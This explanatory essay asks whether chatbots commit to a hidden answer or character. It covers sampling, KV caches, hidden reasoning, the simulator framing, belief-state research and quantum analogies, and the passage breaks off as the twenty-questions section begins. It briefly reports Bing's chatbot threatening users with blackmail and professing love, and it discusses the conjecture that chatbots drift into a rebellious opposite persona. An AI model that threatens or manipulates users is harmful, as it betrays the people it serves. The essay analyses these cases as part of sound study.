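# Does a chatbot commit to a character or a hidden answer? The superposition picture and the twenty-questions argument

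## How a chatbot produces a reply, and what it carries from one turn to the next

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, and most chatbots will agree to play twenty questions. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object, and it replies with something like "I have thought of an object." The puzzle is whether anything in the system determines the object before the user asks the first question.

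Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot hosting a game of twenty questions does not settle on a hidden object. They used the game to support a broader claim, that a chatbot does not settle on a single character to play either. Both claims depend on a few facts about the software. The language model, the part of a chatbot that produces the words, does no work on the game between questions. It builds each reply from the text it receives at that moment.

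### From probabilities to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. It takes in a sequence of tokens, called the context, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(next token | context). The context includes everything the model receives: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and, in some systems, other text that the user never sees. The model computes these probabilities with a type of neural network called a transformer, using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards.

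A much simpler step, called sampling, then draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the context, the model computes new probabilities, and the loop repeats until the reply is complete. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 draws, each depending on the results of the earlier ones.

Suppose the guesser has given up and asked what the object was. The reply so far is "It was a", and the model gives "piano" a probability of 0.5, "clock" 0.3 and "kettle" 0.2. The program generates a random number between 0 and 1. The next word is "piano" if the number is below 0.5, "clock" if it is from 0.5 to 0.8, and "kettle" if it is above 0.8. The program adds only the chosen word to the context and doesn't use the random number again.

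A setting called temperature controls how much chance there is in the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Low temperatures favour the leading candidate, high ones even out the field, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. For the invented figures above, the arithmetic comes out like this:

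| Temperature | Piano | Clock | Kettle | Chance that two separate draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 62% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 65.5% |

The top row is a simplification. Companies process many users' requests in one batch, and the make-up of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and occasionally a different token. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that, for this reason, temperature zero does not guarantee identical output.

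Developers mostly can't change the temperature on the newest models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from their requests whenever the model reasons before it replies.

### Base models and assistants

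The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In the first, developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of human text. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening of a play, it produces more of the play.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a simple way to turn such a model into a chatbot. A developer places it inside a program that alternates its text with the user's, and puts a preamble describing a helpful assistant, along with some sample dialogue, at the start of the context. The most likely continuation of that script is whatever the assistant in it would say next.

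Commercial chatbots also go through a second stage, called post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which people or another model rate the replies, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more probable. The result is an assistant with a stable manner and a set of rules. Shanahan and colleagues wrote that they focused on the base model, although ChatGPT, the chatbot they name in the twenty-questions example, is post-trained.

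Post-training can change the probabilities drastically, but the assistant still turns a context into probabilities, and the program still draws one token at a time.

### One text, supplied again at every turn

OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". To make a conversation out of such requests, the software around the model sends all the earlier messages along with the new one. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude's input at each turn is likewise the whole previous history plus the current message, and its output then becomes part of the next turn's input. OpenAI also lets developers send a reference to the previous response instead of the old messages, which saves them some programming, but it still bills them for every earlier token as input.

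At the third question of a guessing game, the context consists of the developer's instructions, the request to think of an object, the reply "I have thought of an object", the first two questions with their answers, and the new question. The model computes the probabilities for its next answer from this text, which does not name a chosen object such as "piano".

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (up to a million tokens for current Claude models). When a conversation exceeds that limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. A game of twenty questions is far too short to reach the limit.

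Many chat products have a button that regenerates the latest reply. The software discards that reply and runs the loop again from the same context, with new random draws. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible continuations of a conversation as a branching tree, in which sampling selects one path. Regeneration returns to the branching point before the reply and samples again. With the figures above and a temperature of 1, the second attempt would name a different object from the first 62% of the time. The twenty-questions argument relies on differences of this kind.

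### Where an unspoken object could be

If the visible conversation does not contain the object, some other part of the system may. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) checked each place where a deployed assistant keeps information, using a game in which the chatbot is supposed to hold a secret five-digit number.

The weights are the least promising place to look for a hidden answer, because all users share the same weights and a conversation does not change them. The weights may well make "piano" a more likely answer than "kettle", but they do so in every user's game.

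The transcript, the part of the context that the user can see, grows during the conversation and includes the model's own output. If the model wrote its chosen object there in plain words, the object would stay in the context for the whole game, but the guesser could read it, which would defeat the purpose of the game. The developer's instructions are hidden from the guesser, but the developer writes them before the game begins, so they contain an object only if the developer included one.

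Some products also have a long-term memory. ChatGPT, for example, stores "saved memories" and other information from past chats and uses them to personalise later ones. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that OpenAI designed this store for facts about the user, and that the user can inspect it. It therefore doesn't give the chatbot a private place to keep notes on a game in progress.

#### The cache of intermediate results

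The next candidate, the KV cache, is less familiar and deserves closer scrutiny. A transformer computes the probabilities for the next token from all the tokens before it, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token at every layer. Recalculating these lists for every new token would repeat a lot of work, so the software stores them in the KV cache. *SwiftCache* (2026) explains that systems can also reuse the cache between turns, because each turn of a chat begins with the same text as the one before.

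So the cache, as well as the text, can survive from one question to the next. For Gemma 3-4B, a small model from Google, the cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token, while the token itself takes only a few bytes. The cache might plausibly hold an object that the chatbot has chosen but not named.

The reason for doubting it is that the cache is a by-product of the text. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, states the point as a lemma. Write t₁, …, tᵢ for the first i tokens and KVᵢ for the keys and values at position i. Then

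KVᵢ = F(t₁, …, tᵢ),

where F is a function that the model's weights fix completely. The proof is short: every step between the tokens and the cache is ordinary arithmetic on the tokens and the weights, with no dice anywhere. It follows that any randomness in the cache came in with the tokens. It also follows that one could delete the cache in the middle of a conversation and rebuild it from the text.

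*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models of up to four billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model produced 30 tokens twice, always taking the most probable token, once using its cache and once reprocessing the entire text at every step. As the lemma predicts, the two outputs matched on all 30 tokens for all six models. The runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. This was a small test on small models.

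The tokens and the weights determine the cache only up to rounding error. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that at 16-bit precision, runs with and without the cache produce different tokens, because the two procedures add the same numbers in different orders. This difference is reproducible on the same hardware, unlike the batching effects described earlier, which depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. Rounding error can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, but it is hard to see how it could record a piano as the hidden answer.

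When the chatbot produced "I have thought of an object", chance entered only through the draws between words that could stand in that sentence, such as "thought" or "picked". The program did not draw between a piano and a kettle. Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that if a model "decides" on a number without writing it as tokens, the decision leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware. The loop described above supports a slightly stronger conclusion, that no step in it could have chosen an object at random without producing a token that shows the choice.

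The lemma is compatible with a strong bias towards pianos. The request and the weights together might produce one, and the cache might well contain numbers that reflect it. But the same text would produce the same bias in every copy of the conversation, so it would not be a choice made by chance in this particular game. Chance can also have an indirect effect through the wording of a reply. A reply that opens with "Sure" leaves a different context from one that opens with "Okay", and the probabilities of the various objects may differ a little between the two, but that difference comes from words the user can see.

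#### Hidden reasoning

The last candidate is text that the user does not normally read. A reasoning model is a language model that produces working before its visible reply, in which it restates the problem, tries approaches and checks intermediate results. The program draws the tokens of this working in the same way as any others. A reasoning model could therefore write "I will choose a piano" in its working and then tell the user only that it is ready. In that case the program has actually drawn one object from among several, and the working contains a record of which one.

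Whether a model's reasoning is kept for the next turn depends on the product. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. Anthropic's current models also keep it, as do its Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and its Sonnet models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Older Claude models drop it when the user sends a new message.

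Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a developer's program receives the reasoning in encrypted form and resends it with the earlier messages at each exchange. Claude.ai, the company's own chat product, does this automatically.

Reasoning that stays in the context in this way could preserve an object for a whole game, but only if the model writes one down. Anthropic's models may not, because they decide how much to reason based on the difficulty of the request and can skip reasoning for one as simple as "Think of an object."

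A chatbot is a transcript-only agent if it has no hidden reasoning or if its software discards that reasoning after each turn. Each reply then depends only on the developer's fixed instructions, the visible conversation and fresh randomness. ChatGPT was a transcript-only agent when Shanahan and colleagues wrote about it in May 2023.

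## The claim that a chatbot holds a distribution over characters

In May 2023 ChatGPT had nowhere to store a chosen object or personality between questions. Shanahan and colleagues argued that a chatbot "generates a distribution of characters, and refines that distribution as the dialogue progresses". They considered it more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has prepared a part and knows things about the character that the script leaves out, such as the character's history and dislikes.

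A character, or simulacrum, is a speaker whom the text portrays as having traits, beliefs and a manner. A distribution over characters gives each possible character a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Shanahan and colleagues also call this distribution a superposition, a word they borrow from physics.

Their examples include Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened some users with blackmail and told others that it loved them. They point out that a model's training text includes a great many novels and screenplays, which are full of love triangles. A conversation with the right tone can therefore make the model likely to speak as a rejected lover, whatever Microsoft intended.

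### Where the idea came from

Two of the three authors, Reynolds and McDonell, had published part of the idea two years earlier. Their *Multiversal views on language models* (2021) described GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as a generator of branching stories. They ran the model several times on the same opening, kept all the continuations and then continued each of those. They were building a tool for writers, and their five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it.

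Reynolds and McDonell distinguished two ways in which an unfinished story is open. They used "dynamic multiplicity" for openness about what happens next, such as whether the hero finds a way out of trouble. The present situation is also open, because no description covers everything, and they called this "interpretational multiplicity". For example, the text so far may not settle whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil. If a model continues the story many times, the mentor will turn out to be good in some versions and evil in others. The hidden object in a guessing game is also an unstated fact about the present, although Reynolds and McDonell were writing about fiction and made no claim about chatbots.

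In September 2022 a writer using the pseudonym Janus published "Simulators", a long post on the forum LessWrong. In *Large Language Models*, a summary of his own research, Shanahan writes that the role-play paper "draws heavily" on this post. Janus distinguished the model, called the simulator, from the characters that appear in its text, called simulacra. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens in an exam hall, though nobody blames them when a student gets a question wrong. Similarly, a character in a model's output can have a goal that the model doesn't have, and the same model can produce characters with conflicting goals.

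The probabilities came to the fore in March 2023. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, proposed that a model begins with a probability for each process that could have produced a text, and that a prompt changes these probabilities in roughly the way Bayes' rule requires. (Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds released their preprint that May. They applied the idea to the chatbot's own identity and added both the game of twenty questions and the contrast between the actor and the improviser. They recommended moving between this description and the simpler view that a chatbot plays one character, since each has its uses. *Nature* published the paper online in November 2023, and the abstract of the accepted version matches the preprint's almost word for word.

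### The claim as a formula

One can write the claim as a weighted average, which statisticians call a mixture:

P(next | context) = Σ P(c | context) × P(next | c, context)

The sum runs over all characters c, and "next" can stand for a token or a line of dialogue. P(c | context) is the probability that the speaker is c, given the conversation so far. P(next | c, context) is the probability that c would continue the conversation with that token or line.

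Suppose only two characters fit a conversation. One is a helpful assistant, with probability 0.9, and the other is a prankster who usually imitates a helpful assistant, with probability 0.1. The assistant produces a rude line with probability 0.01 and the prankster with probability 0.4. The overall probability of a rude line is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049, or about one in twenty.

Now suppose that the program happens to draw a rude line. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the prankster is the part of the 0.049 that came from the prankster:

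P(prankster | rude line) = (0.1 × 0.4) / 0.049 ≈ 0.82

The rude line is now part of the context, and it makes further rudeness much more likely:

| Rude lines so far | Probability of the prankster | Probability that the next line is rude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 39.8% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 40.0% |

The software does not need to store the 82% between turns, because the text and the starting probabilities are enough to recalculate it.

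A polite first line has a much smaller effect, lowering the probability of the prankster from 10% to 6.3%. It takes ten polite lines in a row to bring it below 0.1%. Nardo saw a similar asymmetry in the behaviour of Bing's chatbot and conjectured that chatbots would eventually turn into the rebellious opposite of the character their developers wanted, which Nardo called a waluigi. Nardo argued that one rude line is enough to identify the prankster, but no polite line can rule the prankster out.

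The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Rude lines raise the prankster's probability a lot but are rare, while polite lines lower it a little but are common. The two effects cancel exactly: 0.049 × 0.816 + 0.951 × 0.063 = 0.1. In a very long conversation the prankster would take over about one time in ten, which is the same as its starting probability. Nardo makes the general point in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a post from later the same month: if the context is unlimited, the expected change in each character's probability is zero. A steady drift towards the prankster needs another cause. In that post's toy model, the cause is a short context. Old polite lines drop out of it and stop counting as evidence.

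### Three things the claim could mean

People can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about what happens inside the network. The least ambitious use of the formula is to describe behaviour. On this reading, the chatbot replies as one would expect if the speaker's identity were uncertain in this way, and thinking about possible speakers helps people predict the replies. This reading doesn't require anything inside the network to correspond to the prankster's 10%.

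Shanahan and colleagues write that they do not mean to imply that a chatbot explicitly represents simulacra, and add: "There is no need to take a stance on this here." They wanted a vocabulary for chatbot behaviour that is useful, fits the way the software works and does not treat the software as a person.

On the inferential reading, the network computes something like an estimate of who is speaking as it processes a conversation, and uses this estimate to predict the next token. There is a decent reason to expect this. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to another, so inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. Training on prediction may therefore produce a network that makes such inferences. But the same reasoning would apply to any shortcut that helps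 prediction, and whether training found this one is an empirical question.

Finally, someone might take "superposition" literally and hold that many characters exist in the chatbot at once. Some wording in the role-play paper suggests this reading, such as the statement that a chatbot "maintains a superposition of simulacra". Nardo writes that the argument of *The Waluigi Effect* does not depend on whether one takes the existence of simulacra literally or as a loose way of talking.

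The formula doesn't support the literal reading. A detective with three suspects has a probability distribution over culprits, but that doesn't mean there are three culprits. If researchers found a number inside a network that rose from 0.10 to 0.82 after a rude line, that number would be an estimate about a prankster. To show that a prankster existed there alongside an assistant, they would need a separate argument about what it takes for a character to exist.

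### The same probabilities from different characters

The descriptive reading may seem too safe to be interesting, because one can split any probability distribution into a weighted average in many ways. Nardo called this the "Preferred Decomposition Problem" and gave two ways of splitting that always work.

One way is to posit a single character with a weight of 1. In the example, this would be a moody assistant who is rude 4.9% of the time at the start, 32.8% of the time after one rude line, and so on. The other is to posit a separate character for every possible text, who can only recite that text, and to weight each character by the probability of its text. Both produce the same replies, with the same probabilities, as the assistant and the prankster. Nardo concluded that the theory as it stood was "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

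Nardo's own illustration is the prompt "Alice tosses a coin 100 times and the results were". Suppose a model gives every sequence of results the same small probability, except for two, say all heads and all tails, which get much more. Several sets of coins would explain this equally well. The one that seems natural has three coins: a fair one, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Another has a single strange coin that behaves fairly about 90% of the time, and a third has about 10³⁰ coins, each of which can produce only one sequence.

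The objection is correct that the formula by itself predicts nothing. Some set of characters will always satisfy it, so no observation could refute it. Any predictions have to come from the choice of characters.

Nardo's advice on prompts shows how a prediction can depend on that choice. Developers often tell a model that the character it is playing is very clever, hoping for more accurate answers. According to Nardo, this backfires when the praise becomes absurd, as with a character whose IQ is 9,000, because such descriptions mostly occur in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make silly mistakes to keep the plot moving. Nardo therefore predicts that accuracy first rises with praise and then falls. This could turn out to be wrong, and it depends on what Nardo knows about fiction, since the mixture formula is equally compatible with the opposite result.

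One pragmatic answer is to choose whichever characters help people predict the model. If GPT-4 is continuing a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, it makes sense to speak of a Caesar character as long as historians of the late Roman Republic can best predict what comes next. Nardo accepted that such experts would be useful but thought the answer incomplete, and hoped that some objective feature of trained networks would single out one way of splitting the distribution. The post does not identify such a feature. The pragmatic answer seems good enough for the descriptive reading, which is only meant to give useful predictions.

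Minder and colleagues define a persona more strictly, as the set of characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker and that, together with the situation, predict behaviour. This rules out the characters who can recite only one text, since nothing about them carries over to a second document. It also rules out the moody assistant, because one must already know the model's replies to say what the moody assistant is like.

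A prankster, by contrast, is a type that people know from elsewhere. Anyone who suspects a prankster after one rude line should also expect false directions and fake apologies, even if the conversation has included neither. If a model became ruder after a rude line but stayed just as truthful, "prankster" would describe it poorly. So the descriptive reading can fail a test if someone names the characters in advance.

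### Evidence that networks infer hidden causes

The inferential reading needs evidence from inside a network. The cleanest evidence comes from artificial text, because the experimenters know exactly what the hidden cause is. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple machine with a few internal states. At each step it emits a token and either changes state or returns to the same one, and an observer sees only the tokens.

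To predict such a machine as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of the probability of each hidden state and revise these probabilities after every token. Shai and colleagues call the set of probabilities a belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after the token x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each starting state, the probability of emitting x and moving to each state. The **1** is a column of ones that adds up the terms, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. The update for the prankster is the same calculation, simplified by assuming that an assistant never turns into a prankster.

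The first machine had three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state, and for this machine the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues took the 64 numbers that the network's final layer produces at each position and fitted a linear formula to convert them into the correct belief state. The converted points reproduced the fractal, even though the network never saw the hidden states during training.

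A formula that uses 64 numbers might fit almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. They fitted the formula to 20% of the data, and it still worked on the other 80%. The formula became more accurate as training went on. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each text had the wrong one, the pattern disappeared.

The second experiment tests whether the network represents belief states or only next-token probabilities. The first could not clearly distinguish the two, because a network trained to predict the next token must contain those probabilities, and they closely track the belief states of the first machine. The second machine emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Many of its 36 possible belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens. The distances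 between the network's internal representations of these states closely matched the distances between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match), and matched the differences between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information about the hidden state that it did not need to predict the next token.

This is strong evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a network that tracks a distribution over hidden causes. It weakens the non-uniqueness objection but does not fully answer it. A different machine could describe the same sequences, and because the experimenters fit their formula after training, they might find that machine's belief states in the network too. The result is also hard to extend from these machines to human speakers, because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text.

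*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to the case of a chatbot. The experimenters gave a language model a list of first-person statements by one persona and asked it for another. They described the model's internal state as a blend of several directions, one per persona, and interpreted each direction's share as the model's belief in that persona. By the end of the list, the correct persona's share averaged 0.96 across three personas. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes these personas, but it doesn't establish that the model weighs the statements as Bayes' rule would, because real language has no correct distribution to compare with. The experimenters also chose the personas, so the experiment can't show whether the model would divide speakers up in the same way.

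Another kind of evidence comes from a model's surprise at a text, which is higher when the model gives the tokens lower probabilities. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured a model's surprise at text it had produced while playing a role, using one prompt that named the role and an ordinary one that did not. Surprise was low from the first words when the prompt named the role. With the ordinary prompt, it started much higher and fell towards the same level over several dozen tokens. The mixture formula predicts this pattern. In the prankster example, the first rude line has a probability of 4.9%, but the third has a probability of 39.8%, almost the same as if the prompt had announced a prankster at the outset.

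The paper calls its Bayesian interpretation speculative, and there are two reasons to agree. A model could show the same fall in surprise by picking up the text's vocabulary and sentence patterns, without estimating anything about the speaker. The curves are also running averages from the start of the text, so a few very surprising opening words would keep the average high for dozens of tokens even if the model had adjusted almost at once.

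Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explicitly adopt the mixture formula, treating a base model as a mixture of possible speakers, each with particular emotions, beliefs and goals. They tested seven base models on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and task-oriented dialogues. The base models predicted real people's replies about as well as their own, whereas the post-trained versions of the same models predicted people's replies much less well than their own. This suggests that a base model's overall probabilities resemble the variety of human speech. It doesn't show how the network produces those probabilities, since Nardo's single moody character could produce the same ones.

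Kang and colleagues also draw a practical consequence for researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. If a researcher runs a model twice on a prompt describing a 40-year-old nurse from Leeds, the nurse may mention two children in one run and have none in the other. Kang and colleagues say this "is not a model error", because many people fit the description and each run has narrowed them down differently. They add that the new details were not already in the earlier text or in the network's internal state. A researcher who wants the nurse to have two children in the next conversation has to include them in the prompt.

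## What the quantum comparison gets right and wrong

Shanahan and colleagues borrow other terms from quantum physics besides "superposition". They call the tree of possible continuations a "multiverse" and describe drawing a token as a "collapse" of the possible next tokens to one. But their superposition is an ordinary probability distribution, which differs from a quantum superposition, as a short calculation shows.

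### Amplitudes can cancel

Physicists describe the state of a quantum system with two possible outcomes, 0 and 1, using two numbers called amplitudes, one for each outcome. An amplitude can be negative or a complex number. Squaring its absolute value gives the probability of that outcome, so the two squares must add up to one.

*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) compares two such states:

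plus: amplitude 1/√2 for 0, and 1/√2 for 1

minus: amplitude 1/√2 for 0, and −1/√2 for 1

All four squares are 1/2, so measuring either state gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Someone who wrote down only the probabilities would think that the two states were the same. But a standard step called the Hadamard operation tells them apart. It replaces the amplitude of 0 with the sum of the two amplitudes divided by √2, and the amplitude of 1 with their difference divided by √2. For the plus state, this gives

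new amplitude of 0: (1/√2 + 1/√2) / √2 = 1

new amplitude of 1: (1/√2 − 1/√2) / √2 = 0

A measurement now gives 0 every time. If the system starts in the minus state, it gives 1 every time.

For a coin that has landed out of sight, the nearest equivalent of the Hadamard operation is a second toss. The coin can end up tails in two ways, one from each starting side, and their probabilities add: 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. The plus state can also reach outcome 1 in two ways, but their amplitudes are 1/2 and −1/2, so they cancel. Physicists call this interference. Probabilities can't cancel because they are never negative, as *Interference*, a page from a course on quantum computing, points out.

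John Archibald Wheeler's *Law Without Law* (1983) describes a version of this experiment with light. A half-silvered mirror splits a beam in two, and ordinary mirrors steer the two beams to a crossing point, with a light detector beyond it on each side. If nothing stands at the crossing point, each photon (a particle of light) sets off one of the detectors, and each detector registers about half the photons. If the experimenter puts a second half-silvered mirror there, one of the detectors never goes off. If each photon had taken just one route, unknown to anyone, the second mirror would split the photons from each route evenly, and both detectors would go off. A superposition of two routes is therefore more than ignorance about which route the photon took.

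The distribution over characters works like the coin. The weighted-average formula multiplies and adds probabilities, none of which is negative. Suppose two characters are equally likely, and each would tell a joke next with probability 1/2. The formula then gives the joke a probability of 1/2. In a quantum superposition of the two, the joke could have any probability from 0 to 1, depending on how the amplitudes combined. Nothing in the role-play paper predicts such departures from the weighted average.

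In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo calls the weights of the characters "amplitudes", although they are ordinary probabilities. Nardo was mainly interested in another parallel, which is that quantum states share the ambiguity behind the Preferred Decomposition Problem. The plus state is an equal superposition of 0 and 1, but 0 is also an equal superposition of plus and minus, so the mathematics doesn't single out one set of components. Nardo proposed adapting physicists' answers to this problem but did not set out those answers in that post. The parallel is fair, but it doesn't make the characters quantum, because ordinary mixtures are ambiguous too.

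A network can represent a quantum state in one limited sense. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on artificial sequences that a device could generate using a single two-outcome quantum system as its memory. No finite-state hidden Markov model can generate the same sequences. They looked for belief states using Shai and colleagues' method, but here the belief states described the quantum memory. The fit was good for trained networks and poor for untrained ones.

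Riechers and colleagues call these representations "nominally quantum" because the networks run on ordinary computers. The networks calculate with a description of a quantum system, as a physics student might on paper. If a chatbot's network estimates who is speaking, the result suggests that its estimate need not be a list of separate characters with a probability for each. But the experiment did not involve characters, and the networks' predictions were still ordinary probabilities.

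### Wheeler's game without a word

Wheeler used twenty questions to explain quantum measurement decades before people played it with chatbots. In his story, a guesser leaves the room at a party so that the other guests can agree on a word, but they secretly agree not to choose one. Each guest can answer "yes" or "no" as they please, as long as they have in mind some word that fits their own answer and all the earlier ones. This gets harder as the game goes on, so the answers take longer. Eventually the guesser asks whether the word is "cloud", and the reply is "yes".

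The guesser's questions helped create the word, and different questions would have led to a different word. The guesser had assumed that the word already existed, just as physicists once assumed that an electron has a position and a momentum before anyone measures them. The guesser had only partial control, because the guests chose the answers. Similarly, an experimenter chooses what to measure but not the result. Wheeler admitted that the comparison "misses much". In *Information, Physics, Quantum* (1989), he summarized its lesson as "No question, no answer".

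In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) describes a classroom guessing game and notes that a chatbot host resembles Wheeler's party. The resemblance is closest if one thinks of each chatbot turn as a new guest. A guest hears all the earlier answers but does not know what words the earlier guests had in mind. Similarly, a transcript-only agent starts each turn with the visible conversation and no record of an object.

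Wheeler's guests follow a stricter rule, though. Each of them has to find a word that fits all the answers so far, including their own, so the answers always describe at least one thing. They pause for a long time because they are checking for such a word. A chatbot's software doesn't enforce this rule. The model has learned to produce answers that usually fit together, but it could say "yes" to a series of questions even when no single object fits all those answers.

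Wheeler's party game also involves no quantum effects. The guests arrive at a word that nobody chose beforehand by making ordinary choices, with the rule that each answer must fit the earlier ones. Possibilities never cancel each other, as they can for an electron. A chatbot can therefore resemble the game very closely without sharing the feature that makes quantum mechanics strange.

How much the questions influence the outcome depends on how the answers are chosen. Suppose the only possible objects are a piano, a clock and a kettle, and the guests toss a fair coin whenever both "yes" and "no" are still possible. Asking about the piano first gives it a 50% chance of being the final object, while asking about the kettle first gives the kettle that chance instead. A host who follows the mixture formula exactly, starting with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, says "yes" with a probability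 equal to the fitting objects' combined share of the remaining probability.

| Host | Order of questions | Piano | Clock | Kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing guests | Piano, then clock | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Coin-tossing guests | Kettle, then clock | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Exact mixture | Piano, then clock | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Exact mixture | Kettle, then clock | 50% | 30% | 20% |

With the exact mixture, the questions determine which random draws happen but don't change the overall probability of each object. If someone plays each game only once, this host's transcripts will look just like those of a host who secretly picks an object at the start with the same probabilities. So Wheeler's lesson that different questions lead to a different word applies fully to the coin-tossing guests but only weakly to an ideal mixture. A real chatbot need not follow either rule, because training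 determines its probability of saying "yes".

### What "multiverse" and "collapse" suggest

Reynolds and McDonell took the idea of a multiverse from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. They wrote that a language model can generate a universe of this kind. The word "multiverse" is useful because it conveys that one early draw can send a conversation in a new direction and that a single transcript shows only one of many possible paths.

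The comparison can also mislead readers into thinking that the other conversations are taking place somewhere. When the program draws "piano" rather than "clock", the model has computed a probability for "clock", but no computer works out what would have followed it. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ different replies of 200 tokens, and the program writes only one of them. Another branch exists only if the program goes back and draws again, as in the writing tool built by Reynolds and McDonell. *Link to Language models are multiverse generators*, a post recommending an essay by Janus on the same theme, calls the comparison an analogy and a "playful metaphysical frame", which seems sensible.

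Users influence a chatbot's reply through what they type, not by looking at it. The program draws each token before the text reaches a screen, even if the user has walked away. Popular accounts of quantum mechanics encourage another mistake, the idea that looking settles the matter. Scientific American's *Do Our Questions Create the World?* presents Wheeler as holding that the universe requires observation "and thus consciousness itself". Yet Wheeler warned that consciousness "has nothing whatsoever to do with the quantum process". In his account, a measurement is complete once there is an irreversible record, such as a darkened grain in photographic film, whether or not anyone looks at it.

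"Collapse" can also make the draw sound mysterious. In physics, the word refers to the effect of measuring a state such as plus, which, according to *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025), randomly leaves the system in state 0 or state 1. Physicists disagree about whether this is a real event. Lecture slides from the Santa Fe Institute (2012) call it "rather bizarre" to treat collapse as real, because measurements would then be a special kind of event in physics. Drawing a token raises no such puzzle, since a programmer can read the code that does it.

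The word "collapse" suits tokens better than characters. Each draw selects exactly one token but usually leaves many characters possible. One rude line made the prankster likely but left the helpful assistant possible. Shanahan and colleagues keep to this distinction, using "collapse" for tokens but writing that each answer in the guessing game "shrinks" the set of possible objects "a little bit".

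Unlike an unknown quantum state, a chatbot's context can be copied perfectly any number of times, because it is text. Regeneration depends on this. Wheeler mentions a proof by the physicists Wootters and Zurek that a photon cannot be cloned, so an experimenter who receives a photon in an unknown state can't make spare copies, measure one and return to the others.

### "Superposition" in interpretability research

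Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "superposition" for something unrelated to characters or quantum physics. They mean that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a piano.

Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features. It can give each feature an arrow on a flat surface, with the arrows 120 degrees apart, and add up the arrows of the features that are present. To read a feature back, it measures how far the total points along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can recover the right answer by treating negative readings as zero. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which is still enough to identify them. If all three are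 present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero, so the method works well only when few features are present at once.

Superposition in this sense is a way of saving space and has nothing to do with uncertainty. Several features can be present together, as when a sentence is in French and also mentions a piano. But the characters in a chatbot's distribution are competing answers to the question of who is speaking. So evidence that a network packs its features in this way is not evidence that it holds several characters at once.

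## The twenty-questions argument, step by step

Shanahan and colleagues use a guessing game to argue for a superposition of characters. A person asks ChatGPT to "think of an object without saying what it is", asks some yes/no questions, gives up and asks for the answer. ChatGPT names an object that fits all its earlier answers. The person then regenerates that reply, and ChatGPT sometimes names a different object that fits just as well.

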